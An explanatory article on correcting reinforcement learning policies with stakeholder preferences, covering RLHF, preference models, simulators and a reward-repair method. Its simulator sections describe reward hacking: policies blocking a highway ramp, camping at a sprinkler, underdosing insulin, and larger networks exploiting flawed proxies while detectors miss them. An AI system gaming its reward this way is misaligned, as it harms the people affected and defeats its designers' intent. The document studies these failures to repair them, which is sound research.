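# Updating reinforcement learning policies from stakeholder preferences

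## Policies, rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward, a numerical score. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation. Researchers have trained policies in simulators for tasks whose results would affect other people, such as dosing insulin, steering cars on a highway and setting restrictions in an epidemic. When a policy does something nobody wanted, an engineer usually rewrites the reward and trains again, or hired raters judge samples of behaviour and a new policy learns from their judgements. Updating from stakeholder preferences instead changes the policy according to the wishes of the people whose lives or work it affects, expressed through comparisons, surveys, votes or consultations.

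### A policy for pandemic restrictions

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, trained a policy that sets restrictions for a simulated town of 1,000 people with a hospital capacity of 10. The learner is the government, which can raise, lower or keep the current stage of restrictions at each decision. The stages run from 0 (the loosest) to 4 (the strictest). The government cannot see who is infected and receives only noisy test totals and the number of people in hospital at the end of each simulated day. A policy here is a rule for choosing whether to tighten, loosen or keep the restrictions, given the test results and hospital load. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run of the policy, which lasts 120 simulated days.

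The reward for each step is a weighted sum:

reward = −0.4 × overload − 0.1 × (stage^1.5 / 4^1.5)

Overload is the number of critically ill people above the hospital's capacity, divided by that capacity, and is zero when the hospital has room. (A further small penalty discourages frequent changes of stage.) Suppose that 15 people are critically ill and the town is at stage 2. The overload is 0.5, which lowers the reward by 0.2, and the restrictions lower it by about 0.035, so the reward is about −0.235. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

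The weights reflect a value judgement. A day at the strictest stage lowers the reward by 0.1, as much as a day on which the hospital is a quarter over capacity. Kompella and colleagues call their scaling of the stages arbitrary and expect that policy makers would put in the real economic costs. Even then, the reward could leave out something people care about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a pandemic reward that omits the political downsides of lockdowns, and the policy trained on it keeps restrictions high even when few people are infected. A reward function that someone wrote down is in this sense a proxy for the ground-truth reward function, which would express what people really want. The ground-truth function is available only in a simulator, where the researchers have stipulated it.

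### Two standard ways of updating

In the older approach, a designer writes a reward function, trains a policy on it, watches what the policy does, edits the reward and trains again. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward design as this cycle, repeated until the designer finds the result acceptable. One of their examples is a boat-racing program that earned more reward by hitting targets along the course than by heading for the finish. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture that the cycle can eventually produce usable rewards, but that it is slow and ad hoc and needs expertise that many subject specialists lack. An epidemiologist who thinks the lockdowns last too long would have to guess whether to change the 0.1 or the exponent, then wait for a new policy. Whoever edits the reward also decides whose complaints to act on.

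Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces the writing of the reward with learning it from comparisons. Earlier researchers had tried the idea on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to neural networks, with three processes that run side by side:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards higher predicted reward.
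2. Pairs of short clips from these trajectories go to a person, who marks one as better, marks them as equal or declares them incomparable.
3. A reward model, a network that predicts reward, learns to fit all the comparisons collected so far, and its predictions go back into the training of the policy.

Most of the raters were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They watched clips of one to two seconds and took an average of three to five seconds to answer. With 700 human comparisons, policies for simulated robots came close to policies trained on the true reward. Results were less consistent on the seven Atari video games. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policies improved on most of the games, but on Qbert the policy never got past the first level. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single training run, so the differences between tasks are somewhat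 uncertain.

Feedback also has to continue as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues used simulated comparisons collected only at the start of training, the policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned part of the goal from early play, but no comparisons covered the situations the policy reached later.

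Companies now train language models the same way, with the user's prompt as the situation and the reply as the action. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) also describes Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### From comparisons to a reward function

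To get from "this one is better" to a number, RLHF needs an assumption about how people answer. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B depends on the difference between their returns, R(A) and R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If A has a return of 3 and B has a return of 1, the difference is 2 and exp(−2) is about 0.135, so the respondent should choose A with probability 1/1.135, or about 0.88. If the returns are equal, the probability is one half.

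The training turns this around. The answers are known and the returns are not, so the algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ [ y log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred to A) ]

Here y is 1 if the respondent chose A, 0 if they chose B and one half for a tie. With returns of 3 and 1, an answer for A adds 0.13 to the loss and an answer for B adds 2.13, so surprising answers change the reward model most. The prediction depends only on the difference between returns, so 103 and 101 also give 0.88. Multiplying both returns by ten, to 30 and 10, increases that difference and makes the choice of A almost certain. People sometimes press the wrong key even in obvious cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random.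 That lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

The formula describes one respondent with one reward function and some noise. Fitting it to many people's answers pools them into a single reward function. Suppose 100 residents compare a short, strict lockdown with a long, mild one, and 60 choose the short one. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.6, which corresponds to a difference in return of about 0.41. The result would be the same whether all 100 lean very slightly towards the short lockdown or 60 strongly prefer it and 40 strongly prefer the long one, so the fitted reward function doesn't show whether residents are near indifference or deeply divided. Conitzer and colleagues call such pooling "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation", which seems fair.

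There are also doubts about how to model a single respondent's preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use the Bradley–Terry assumption for part of their work in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, but concede that it can be limiting. In the 2025 paper on repairing rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people judging short clips rely less on return than on regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. They therefore ask for comparisons of whole trajectories.

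### Stakeholders and raters

Conitzer and colleagues define the stakeholder population as the people whom a system will affect and whose preferences should therefore ideally count, though some, such as small children, may need others to speak for them. Ordinary RLHF instead recruits the people who give feedback mostly from online labour platforms. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. These contractors were not hired to speak for the public, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne also reports that candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted as soft rejections.

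Coyne calls it extension when raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time for, and a designer who disagrees can simply overrule them. Raters can also supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, which gives designers reason to take notice of an unwelcome answer. Or respondents can have authority, so that their answer settles the matter because of who they are. Stakeholder methods make sense only as evidence or authority, since there is little point in asking residents about a lockdown and then keeping only the answers that match the designer's. Being affected by a decision does not by itself confer authority. On Coyne's account, authority requires a random or representative selection of the population, and probably also the consent of the organisation that runs the system. Angry shop owners who volunteer for a survey are stakeholders, and their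 answers are evidence of what they want, but those answers do not settle the decision. Coyne warns of a kind of laundering in which designers present a decision as the public's while they keep control of it, and so appear to hand over responsibility for any harm.

Responses also depend on what people think they are being asked. A restaurant owner may sincerely prefer the mild lockdown for herself and believe that the strict one is better for the town. "Which of these would you rather live through?" is about her own interests, while "Which would be better for everyone?" calls for a judgement. Of the wordings Coyne compares, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" calls for an estimate of other people's views, while a question that begins "As a representative of the community" calls for a decision on their behalf.

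Answers about facts and answers about interests should be combined differently. If respondents are judging the same question of fact, part of their disagreement is error, and a majority of many independent and reasonably competent judges is more likely to be right than any one of them. If they are reporting their interests, their disagreement shows how those interests differ, and treating it as noise discards the information the survey was meant to collect. Agreement between respondents is then not a measure of quality. Many instructions to raters don't specify which kind of answer to give. For example, InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and they could reasonably wonder whose standards to apply.

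An answer may also express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often produce answers on the spot, from cues in the question, without holding an opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a large effect, but it does not show which verdict was right. Someone torn about a hard case may also answer inconsistently, and filtering out such people would remove a real view. A further assumption is that people answer honestly. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a framework for decisions with several stakeholders, explicitly assumes that their reported preferences are genuine and non-adversarial.

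### Where stakeholder input can enter

Stakeholder preferences can first enter through the choice of reward features, the measurable quantities used to calculate the reward. The pandemic reward has two main features, hospital overload and restriction stage. A parent might also want it to include lost school days. Without that feature, the reward can reflect the parent's wish only through its general penalty on restrictions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) build the list of features through a structured conversation between two language models, one of which stands in for the stakeholder.

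To find weights for the features, a respondent in the same method compares two imagined outcomes, for example few critical cases under a long strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The outcomes differ in at most two features, which the researchers guess makes the choice easier. If the return is a weighted sum of the features and the respondent makes no mistakes, each answer limits the ratio between two weights.

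Where a reward function already exists, stakeholders can correct it. The repair method of 2025 keeps the designer's proxy and adds a learned term:

new reward = proxy reward + correction

The correction comes from comparing runs of the current policy with runs of a reference policy, which in the pandemic example imitates restrictions that real governments used. A resident who sees both could object to the endless lockdown without knowing which part of the reward formula causes it. However, the published experiments used a formula rather than people to judge every comparison.

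When people disagree, designers need an aggregation rule to combine their preferences into one objective, and people can discuss that rule if the designers make it explicit. Conitzer and colleagues suggest combining a small jury's rankings before training the reward model on the result, or predicting each person's ratings separately and combining the predictions for a representative sample of people.

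Stakeholders can also choose among finished policies without changing the reward. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) plots the runs of more than a hundred policies with different trade-offs. A Pareto front is the set of policies that cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another. A hundred policies are too many to compare at a public meeting, so someone has to draw up a shortlist, and that person may make much of the decision by choosing what to include.

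Finally, stakeholders can accept or reject an update. This choice is of little use if they cannot tell whether the new policy is better than the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to this problem than to how systems learn from feedback.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi had earlier sorted human input by the part of the algorithm it changes: the reward function, the policy, the exploration of new actions, or the value function, which estimates future reward. The last three mostly suit a trainer who already knows a good way to do the task, and few residents could say what the restriction stage should be on day 40.

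### What each kind of evidence can establish

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a limit on the cumulative losses of one version of their repair method, assuming that returns are linear in known features and that people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The proof does not cover the version they tested.

A simulation can measure exactly how close an updated policy comes to the ground-truth reward, which is impossible in a real town, but it cannot show that people would answer as the simulated respondents do. Christiano and colleagues trained policies on both human and simulated comparisons. On most Atari games, human comparisons were about as useful as the same number of simulated ones or slightly less so, and often only matched the results from 40% fewer simulated comparisons. On one robot task, human comparisons were clearly more useful, apparently because the raters were told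 to favour a robot that stood upright. Simulation was therefore usually, but not always, the more favourable test, and these raters had no stake in the outcome.

In experiments with people, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that rewording the question moved answers towards the preference model the researchers intended, by a fairly small amount. In a version of the task with chance events, new wording also unintentionally moved answers towards the regret model. These effects could not be found with a formula that computes answers from returns alone.

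Designers can learn about effects outside the environment they specified only from reports from the field. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a news recommender trained to get clicks, which may lead editors to write more sensational headlines even though the designer treated the supply of articles as fixed. They propose Reward Reports, documents that set out what a system optimises and how it may affect different stakeholders, with a log of changes that continues after the system goes into use. No real community had used the pandemic policy when Kompella and colleagues published it, so there was nothing to log. Even a town that used it would see only one course of the epidemic and could not compare it with a second run under the old policy.

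## Simulators and simulated stakeholders

In a simulator, researchers can run the old and new policies from the same starting point. Recent work often reuses a small set of simulators with both a proxy reward and a ground-truth reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) assembled three of them, for pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway traffic, along with the Atari game Riverraid. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same three but replaced Riverraid with a tomato-watering puzzle on a small grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested reward repair on the same four environments.

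### Four environments and their rewards

The versions used for reward repair look like this:

| Environment | The policy observes | The policy chooses | Steps per run | Proxy reward | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | 312 numbers, including test results | to raise, lower or keep the stage | 192 | health and economic outcomes | the same, plus a political cost |
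| Insulin dosing | four hours of glucose readings and doses | a dose every five minutes | 5,760 (20 days) | cost of insulin and hospital visits | risk to the patient's health |
| Highway merging | positions and speeds of the automated cars and their neighbours | the acceleration of each automated car | 300 | average speed of all vehicles | average commute time |
| Tomato watering | 36 numbers describing the grid | one of four actions | 100 | tomatoes watered, plus a bonus at the sprinkler | tomatoes watered |

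The pandemic simulator is the one built by Kompella and colleagues. In their 2026 paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write out a reward without the political cost:

reward = −10 × critical − 0.1 × (stage^1.5 / 4^1.5) − 0.02 × change of stage

Here "critical" is the fraction of the population that is critically ill. The fuller version subtracts a further amount whenever the government tightens restrictions while fewer than 0.5% of people are infected, critically ill or dead:

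political cost = 10 × ((0.005 − affected fraction) / 0.005)²

If the affected fraction is 0.1%, the penalty for tightening by one stage is 6.4, equal to the penalty for 64 steps at the strictest stage. The proxy that led to the needless lockdowns omits this term, and without it the reward gives a policy no incentive to wait for visible signs of infection. The formula covers less than the phrase "political cost" suggests, because it penalises only tightening. A lockdown that began during a real surge therefore incurs no political cost, however long it lasts.

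In the insulin simulator, the patient has type 1 diabetes and wears a glucose monitor with noisy readings. The cost reward charges $0.32 for each unit of insulin and about $0.13 for each reading below 70 mg/dL, to represent the cost of emergency visits. It charges nothing for high glucose unless the patient dies. This proxy reward therefore favours giving too little insulin, and Laidlaw and colleagues show the patient's glucose moving far outside the healthy range.

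For insulin treatment, Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy reward and expected cost as the ground truth, taking the point of view of a patient who struggles to pay for treatment. Larger networks found treatments that lowered the risk of dangerously low glucose but cost this patient more overall. Later researchers reversed the two rewards, making health the ground truth and cost the proxy. Both choices are defensible, and they show how much the "ground truth" depends on which stakeholder the researchers have in mind.

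In the highway simulation, automated cars wait on an entry ramp to merge into traffic driven by simulated humans. Suppose 20 cars slow from 25 to 20 metres per second to let two cars in, and the two also drive at 20, for an average speed of 20. If the two cars stop on the ramp instead, the other 20 keep driving at 25 and the average rises to about 22.7. A policy trained to maximise average speed therefore learns to block the ramp, and the people stuck there never merge. The 2026 paper uses the same simulator with a different ground truth, which combines speeds near a target, safe distances and gentle acceleration, so two results for "traffic control" may refer to different goals.

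The tomato task comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) and is based on a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a version in which a bucket makes every tomato look watered. Laidlaw and colleagues use a sprinkler with the same effect. In the repair experiments, the robot earns true reward only on its first visit to each tomato, but the proxy also rewards it for being at the sprinkler, so the best policy under the proxy is to walk to the sprinkler and stay there. This is a toy problem, but a reader can follow the robot's route and see which part of the reward caused it, which is much harder with 312 numbers and a simulated town.

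### More capable policies under the same proxy

Pan and colleagues studied what happens when the learner improves but the proxy stays the same. They built nine proxies with three kinds of fault. A misweighted proxy weights the right considerations incorrectly, for example by penalizing lane changes too little. A proxy with an ontological fault uses a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope fault measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

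Pan and colleagues then trained neural networks of different sizes, varying the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. Training on five of the nine proxies led to a low true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, which they call a phase transition. On the highway, small networks had the automated cars merge and slightly slow the other cars, while larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp.

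In the pandemic simulator, a larger network tightened restrictions earlier than a smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. Many people might call that good government. It counts as a failure only because the ground-truth reward includes a political penalty, since restrictions without visible illness may cause unrest. The simulator calculates this penalty with a formula, but whether residents would object is an empirical question.

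Network size was only one measure of capability. Finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward in the highway task about the same and lowered the true reward. More testing for infection slightly lowered the true reward in the pandemic task. Longer training on a Riverraid proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In one counterexample, the proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting little, and larger networks usually scored better on the real game as well.

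Checking that a proxy agrees with the true goal on ordinary behaviour does not reliably reveal a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of their cases, including cases where the policy exploited the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues built this pattern into their definition of reward hacking, which requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and that a policy trained on the proxy earn less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation breaks down because training leads to situations that the reference policy rarely or never reaches, such as parking on an entry ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

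Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Every detector in their table scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

These 2022 results use hand-picked proxies and cover too few cases to show how often flawed rewards fail in general. Still, residents who approved the small network after watching it merge smoothly on the highway would have learned little about how a larger network trained on the same reward would behave. An engineer who retrains with more capacity may need to ask for their approval again.

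### How researchers simulate comparisons

The most common simulated respondent is the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers run two policies, sum the ground-truth reward along each trajectory, and use the model to convert the difference into the probability of preferring one trajectory over the other. They then sample an answer with that probability. The learning algorithm receives only the answers, while the researchers also use the ground-truth reward for evaluation.

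How randomly a simulated respondent answers depends on the units of the reward. In the tomato task, Laidlaw and colleagues report true returns of about 5.9 for the reference policy and 8.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. With that difference, the respondent would choose correctly about 94% of the time. Their insulin returns are in the negative tens of thousands, so even if two treatments' returns differed by only 10, the respondent would choose correctly more than 99.99% of the time. Without rescaling, the respondent would therefore make far fewer mistakes in the insulin task than in the tomato task. In the 2026 paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues address this by scaling the returns so that the average probability of choosing the better answer is 0.9. They also test respondents who make no mistakes.

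For reward repair, they could not base the answers on regret, because that requires knowing the best action in every situation, which takes too much computation in these simulators. They compared returns over whole trajectories instead, except in the insulin task. A 20-day run of that task did not fit in memory, so they cut it into three segments of 1,920 steps and compared those. By their own argument, labelling shorter segments by total reward is the less realistic way to imitate a person.

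The other kind of simulated respondent is a language model given a description of what the stakeholder wants. In the 2026 experiments, Gemini 3 answered every comparison three times, and the majority answer was used. In one description for the pandemic, the stakeholder wants few critical cases, loose restrictions where possible and stable rules, and is reluctant to tighten restrictions when infections are low. This description contains no numbers and sounds like something a health official could write. A more detailed version gives numerical trade-offs, such as how much extra critical illness is as bad as a given increase in strictness.

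A language model, not an official, wrote both descriptions from the ground-truth reward, using the reward's code for the detailed one and a summary for the realistic one. The experiment can therefore show how much of a reward function is preserved when it is described in prose and then reconstructed from the model's answers. The simulated stakeholder's preferences already fit a formula, so a harder test would involve someone who has never considered how much illness they would accept to avoid lockdown.

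### What the simulated answers leave out

Fatigue is the easiest omission to quantify. In the repair experiments, each round of feedback pairs every sampled trajectory from one policy with every one from another, which makes 361 comparisons in the highway and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. Even at five seconds each, roughly the pace of Christiano and colleagues' raters with their short clips, 6,241 answers would take almost nine hours, and comparing 192-step epidemics would probably be slower. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting so many labels from experts would be prohibitively costly. The formula is as accurate on the last answer as on the first, so the simulated results don't show how much a person's answers would worsen with fatigue.

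Simulated stakeholders also don't learn from the comparisons they judge. A real resident who sees a hospital overflow in the tenth comparison may regret her first nine answers, but the ground-truth weights stay fixed, and the language model works from the same written description throughout.

Simulations with one ground-truth reward also leave out disagreement between stakeholders, because thousands of answers amount to one person answering thousands of times, and any inconsistency is random noise. The majority vote over three replies from the language model removes still more variation. Researchers could simulate several groups by giving them different formulas or descriptions, but they would then be deciding in advance what the groups disagree about and how strongly.

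Simulated respondents whose answers are generated from the true reward do not exaggerate strategically. A real shop owner who expects others to push for a strict lockdown might claim that even mild rules would ruin her, in order to pull the result towards the middle. Adding random errors to simulated answers does not reproduce this behaviour, because her exaggerations all point in the same direction and depend on what she expects others to say. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested repair with noisier answers, which is a useful check for carelessness but not for strategic exaggeration.

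Some values, such as avoiding loneliness during a lockdown, cannot be part of the reward if nothing in the simulator tracks them. The language model could in principle bring up loneliness, but in the 2026 method, the conversation that builds the list of reward features keeps only objectives that can be calculated from the available observations. Loneliness would therefore be excluded before anyone made a comparison. This is probably the most serious of the gaps, since a missing consideration is often the reason for consulting people.

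### Scoring an update

Once an update has produced a new policy, the researchers run it and measure its average return under the ground-truth reward. Raw returns are hard to compare between environments, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues convert them:

score = (new policy − reference policy) / (policy trained on the true reward − reference policy)

Each term is an average true return. The reference policy scores 0, and a policy trained directly on the true reward scores 1. The last column uses the formula to score policies trained on the proxy alone, based on results that Laidlaw and colleagues report. Each result is the median of five training runs.

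| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward | Score of the proxy-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | −1.8 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 | −18 |
| Highway merging | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 | −41 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | −1.3 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cut off the scale at −1 in their charts for reward repair. This keeps the charts readable but hides the difference between a poor policy and a catastrophic one, so all four of these policies would look equally bad.

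Scores can exceed 1 because training on the true reward doesn't always find the best policy. In the tomato task, Laidlaw and colleagues obtained a return of 9.17, a score of about 1.24, by training on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy.

Scores also depend on the reference policy, whose return sets the zero point of the scale. Their best pandemic policy of this kind had a return of −10.24, which gives a score of 0.21, but it would score 0.56 against a worse reference policy with a return of −20. Comparing scores between papers therefore requires knowing each paper's reference policy. In the repair experiments, the reference policy imitates government restrictions in the pandemic task, a few runs of an automatic insulin controller, a few runs of a standard model of human driving, and, for the tomatoes, a policy that learned on a grid with fewer plants.

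Training a policy just to find out whether its reward function is any good is slow. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which scores the reward function itself. It takes pairs of trajectories that a person has ranked and checks whether the reward function ranks them the same way. The formula is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

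coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. As *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means the reward function reproduces all the person's preferences, and −1 means complete disagreement.

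Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a driving task. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A car that completes the trip 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks the options as safe trip, risky car, parked car, crash. Suppose a passenger agrees with this ranking except that they would rather stay parked than take the risky car. The passenger and the reward function then agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

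If the designer changes the value of a crash to −90, the risky car and the parked car tie at 0, and the coefficient becomes 5/√(6 × 5), about 0.91. At −100, the risky car falls to −1, below the parked car, and the coefficient reaches 1. The coefficient depends only on the order of the returns, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it, and swapping a safe trip with a crash lowers it no more than swapping two nearly equal trips.

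The coefficient needs no ground-truth reward, which is its main advantage for work with real stakeholders. Muslimani and colleagues tested it with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners who had to pick good reward functions for a small test problem. Their success rate was 41% higher when they saw the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions, and 82% preferred having it. The study is small, and the participants were people who choose rewards professionally, not people affected by them.

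In the 2026 paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead use the coefficient to compare a learned reward with the ground-truth reward, over 500 trajectories collected while a policy was training on the ground truth. The choice of trajectories can make a reward function look better than it is. For example, the tomato proxy agrees with the true reward on all trajectories that never touch the sprinkler, so its coefficient on those trajectories would be 1, yet a policy trained on that proxy would go straight to the sprinkler. A high coefficient is good evidence that the rewards agree on the kinds of behaviour in the sample, but weak evidence that they agree on what a new policy will find.

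### SHARPIE and experiments with participants

Replacing the formula with people takes a good deal of software. Participants need a web page that shows them what the policy does, and the software has to record their answers reliably because repeating the experiment is expensive. *SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python framework for this purpose. It wraps around any environment that follows Gymnasium, the usual programming interface for reinforcement learning tasks, and connects it to a web interface where people can watch, advise or take over from a learning program. One module lets participants view and rank trajectories, actions or whole policies. Other parts handle data storage, installation on a cloud server and links to recruitment platforms.

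Two of the eight planned uses concern stakeholders directly. In one, a treasure hunter must weigh treasure against time under water, and the participant picks a policy from a Pareto front. In the other, a hydroelectric dam's operators and the people living upstream and downstream want different things from the water, including power, supply and flood protection. The framework would elicit each party's preferences separately, compute policies with different trade-offs and show the parties example trajectories to inform a joint decision.

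Aydın and colleagues present SHARPIE as work in progress, expect to implement only some of the eight uses at first, and report no experiment with participants. If researchers connected the pandemic simulator to such an interface, they could measure how long people take, when they contradict themselves and where they disagree. They would need to recruit carefully, since someone paid to play a downstream villager does not face a real villager's risk of flooding. A more basic problem is that the 2026 method asks people to compare imagined outcomes, some of them physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they do not yet know whether stakeholders can reason about those meaningfully.

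## Simulation experiments on repairing a reward function

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) adds a learned correction to a designer's proxy reward. It suits cases where the reward function is mostly right but the policy exploits the part that is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it in the pandemic, insulin, highway and tomato simulators. One simulated respondent supplied every preference, so no resident, patient or driver judged the policies.

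### The repair loop

The correction is a neural network. For each step of a run, it takes the situation, the action and the next situation, and outputs a number that the algorithm adds to the proxy reward. Before the first round the correction is zero everywhere. A round then goes as follows:

1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction. In the first round there is no correction yet, so this policy exploits the proxy fully.
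2. Run this policy and the reference policy k times each.
3. Ask the respondent to compare every run of one policy with every run of the other, which makes k² comparisons.
4. Reset the correction network and fit it to all the comparisons collected so far.

The next round trains a policy on the newly corrected reward. The number of runs, k, is 19 for the highway and tomato tasks, 39 for insulin and 79 for the pandemic. The 6,241 comparisons in a pandemic round therefore involve only 158 different runs. A perfectly consistent person could rank these with roughly a thousand comparisons, so a study with people might need far fewer questions. The published experiments did not try this.

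Runs from the reference policy provide a contrast. If every run of the new policy blocks the highway ramp, comparing two of those runs reveals little about blocking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by using pairs of runs from the new policy for half of each batch. This made early results worse in the pandemic and tomato tasks and later results worse in the insulin task. In the pandemic task, though, the mixed batches eventually produced the better policy.

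### What the loss function prevents

To fit the correction, the algorithm minimises a loss with three terms:

loss = fit + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over correctly ranked pairs + λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over the other pairs

Here g is the total correction over a run. A pair is correctly ranked if the original proxy orders its two runs, A and B, as the respondent does. The fit term is the usual cross-entropy loss, calculated from the proxy plus the correction. It penalises a corrected reward that contradicts the respondent's answers.

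Suppose a run in which the automated cars block the ramp has a proxy return of 10, a run in which they merge has 6, and the respondent prefers merging. The preferred run's return is lower by 4, so the model assigns the respondent's preference a probability of 1/(1 + exp(4)), or about 0.02. A correction totaling −6 over the blocking steps lowers the blocking run's return to 4. The merging run's return is then higher by 2, and the probability rises to about 0.88.

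Raising the merging run's return by 6, to 12, would give the same probability, because the model depends only on the difference between the two returns. The fit term alone therefore doesn't distinguish between these repairs. Its gradient pushes the two returns equally in opposite directions, so ordinary training tends to raise one and lower the other. The third term breaks the tie by penalizing any correction to the preferred run. If this is the only wrongly ranked pair, raising the merging run by 6 adds 36λ₂ to the loss and raising it by 3 adds 9λ₂, while lowering the blocking run adds nothing.

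The reference policy is often mediocre, and if its runs gain reward, the next policy is likely to copy them. Lowering the reward of the bad run leaves the rest of the proxy unchanged, so the next policy tries whatever the proxy ranks second, which may be better than both the bad run and the reference run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observed such copying with the ordinary loss in the tomato task, where the reference policy waters only three tomatoes. The learned reward for reaching those three went up, and later policies went to them without exploring the other side of the grid.

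The second term discourages changes to the parts of the proxy that already work. For example, if the proxy gives two runs returns of 8 and 5 and the respondent also prefers the first, the model already gives that preference a probability of 0.95. Moving the returns to 10 and 3 would still lower the fit term by about 0.05. But the second term adds 8λ₁ for that change, assuming this is the only correctly ranked pair, so training is unlikely to produce it unless λ₁ is tiny. The reasoning behind the term is somewhat loose, since a proxy can rank two runs correctly and still get the size of the difference wrong.

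Both λ₁ and λ₂ equal 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs. The penalties are large at first and shrink as comparisons accumulate, so the answers can eventually override them. They are based on a guess that the proxy gives too much reward to something bad. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking fit this description. If a designer had instead left out a benefit, such as days of open schools, the right repair would raise the reward for those days, and the third term would slow that repair.

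### The competing methods

The first baseline is RLHF from scratch, which doesn't use the proxy reward function. It trains five reward networks on the comparisons and selects new pairs of runs to compare where the networks disagree most. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also included runs of the reference policy among the candidates, which makes this baseline stronger than a version that starts from random behaviour.

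Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, had developed a method for robots that is closer to repair. It also keeps an existing reward and adds a learned correction, but it fits the correction with the ordinary loss and limits it to between −1 and 1 per step. In the repair experiments, this method chose the most uncertain pairs of runs from its current policy. The limit may have hurt its performance, because the missing political cost in the pandemic task can exceed 6 in a single step, and a correction of at most 1 could not match that unless the researchers rescaled the reward.

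The third approach leaves the proxy uncorrected and keeps the policy near the reference. It maximises the following quantity:

proxy return − β × distance from the reference policy

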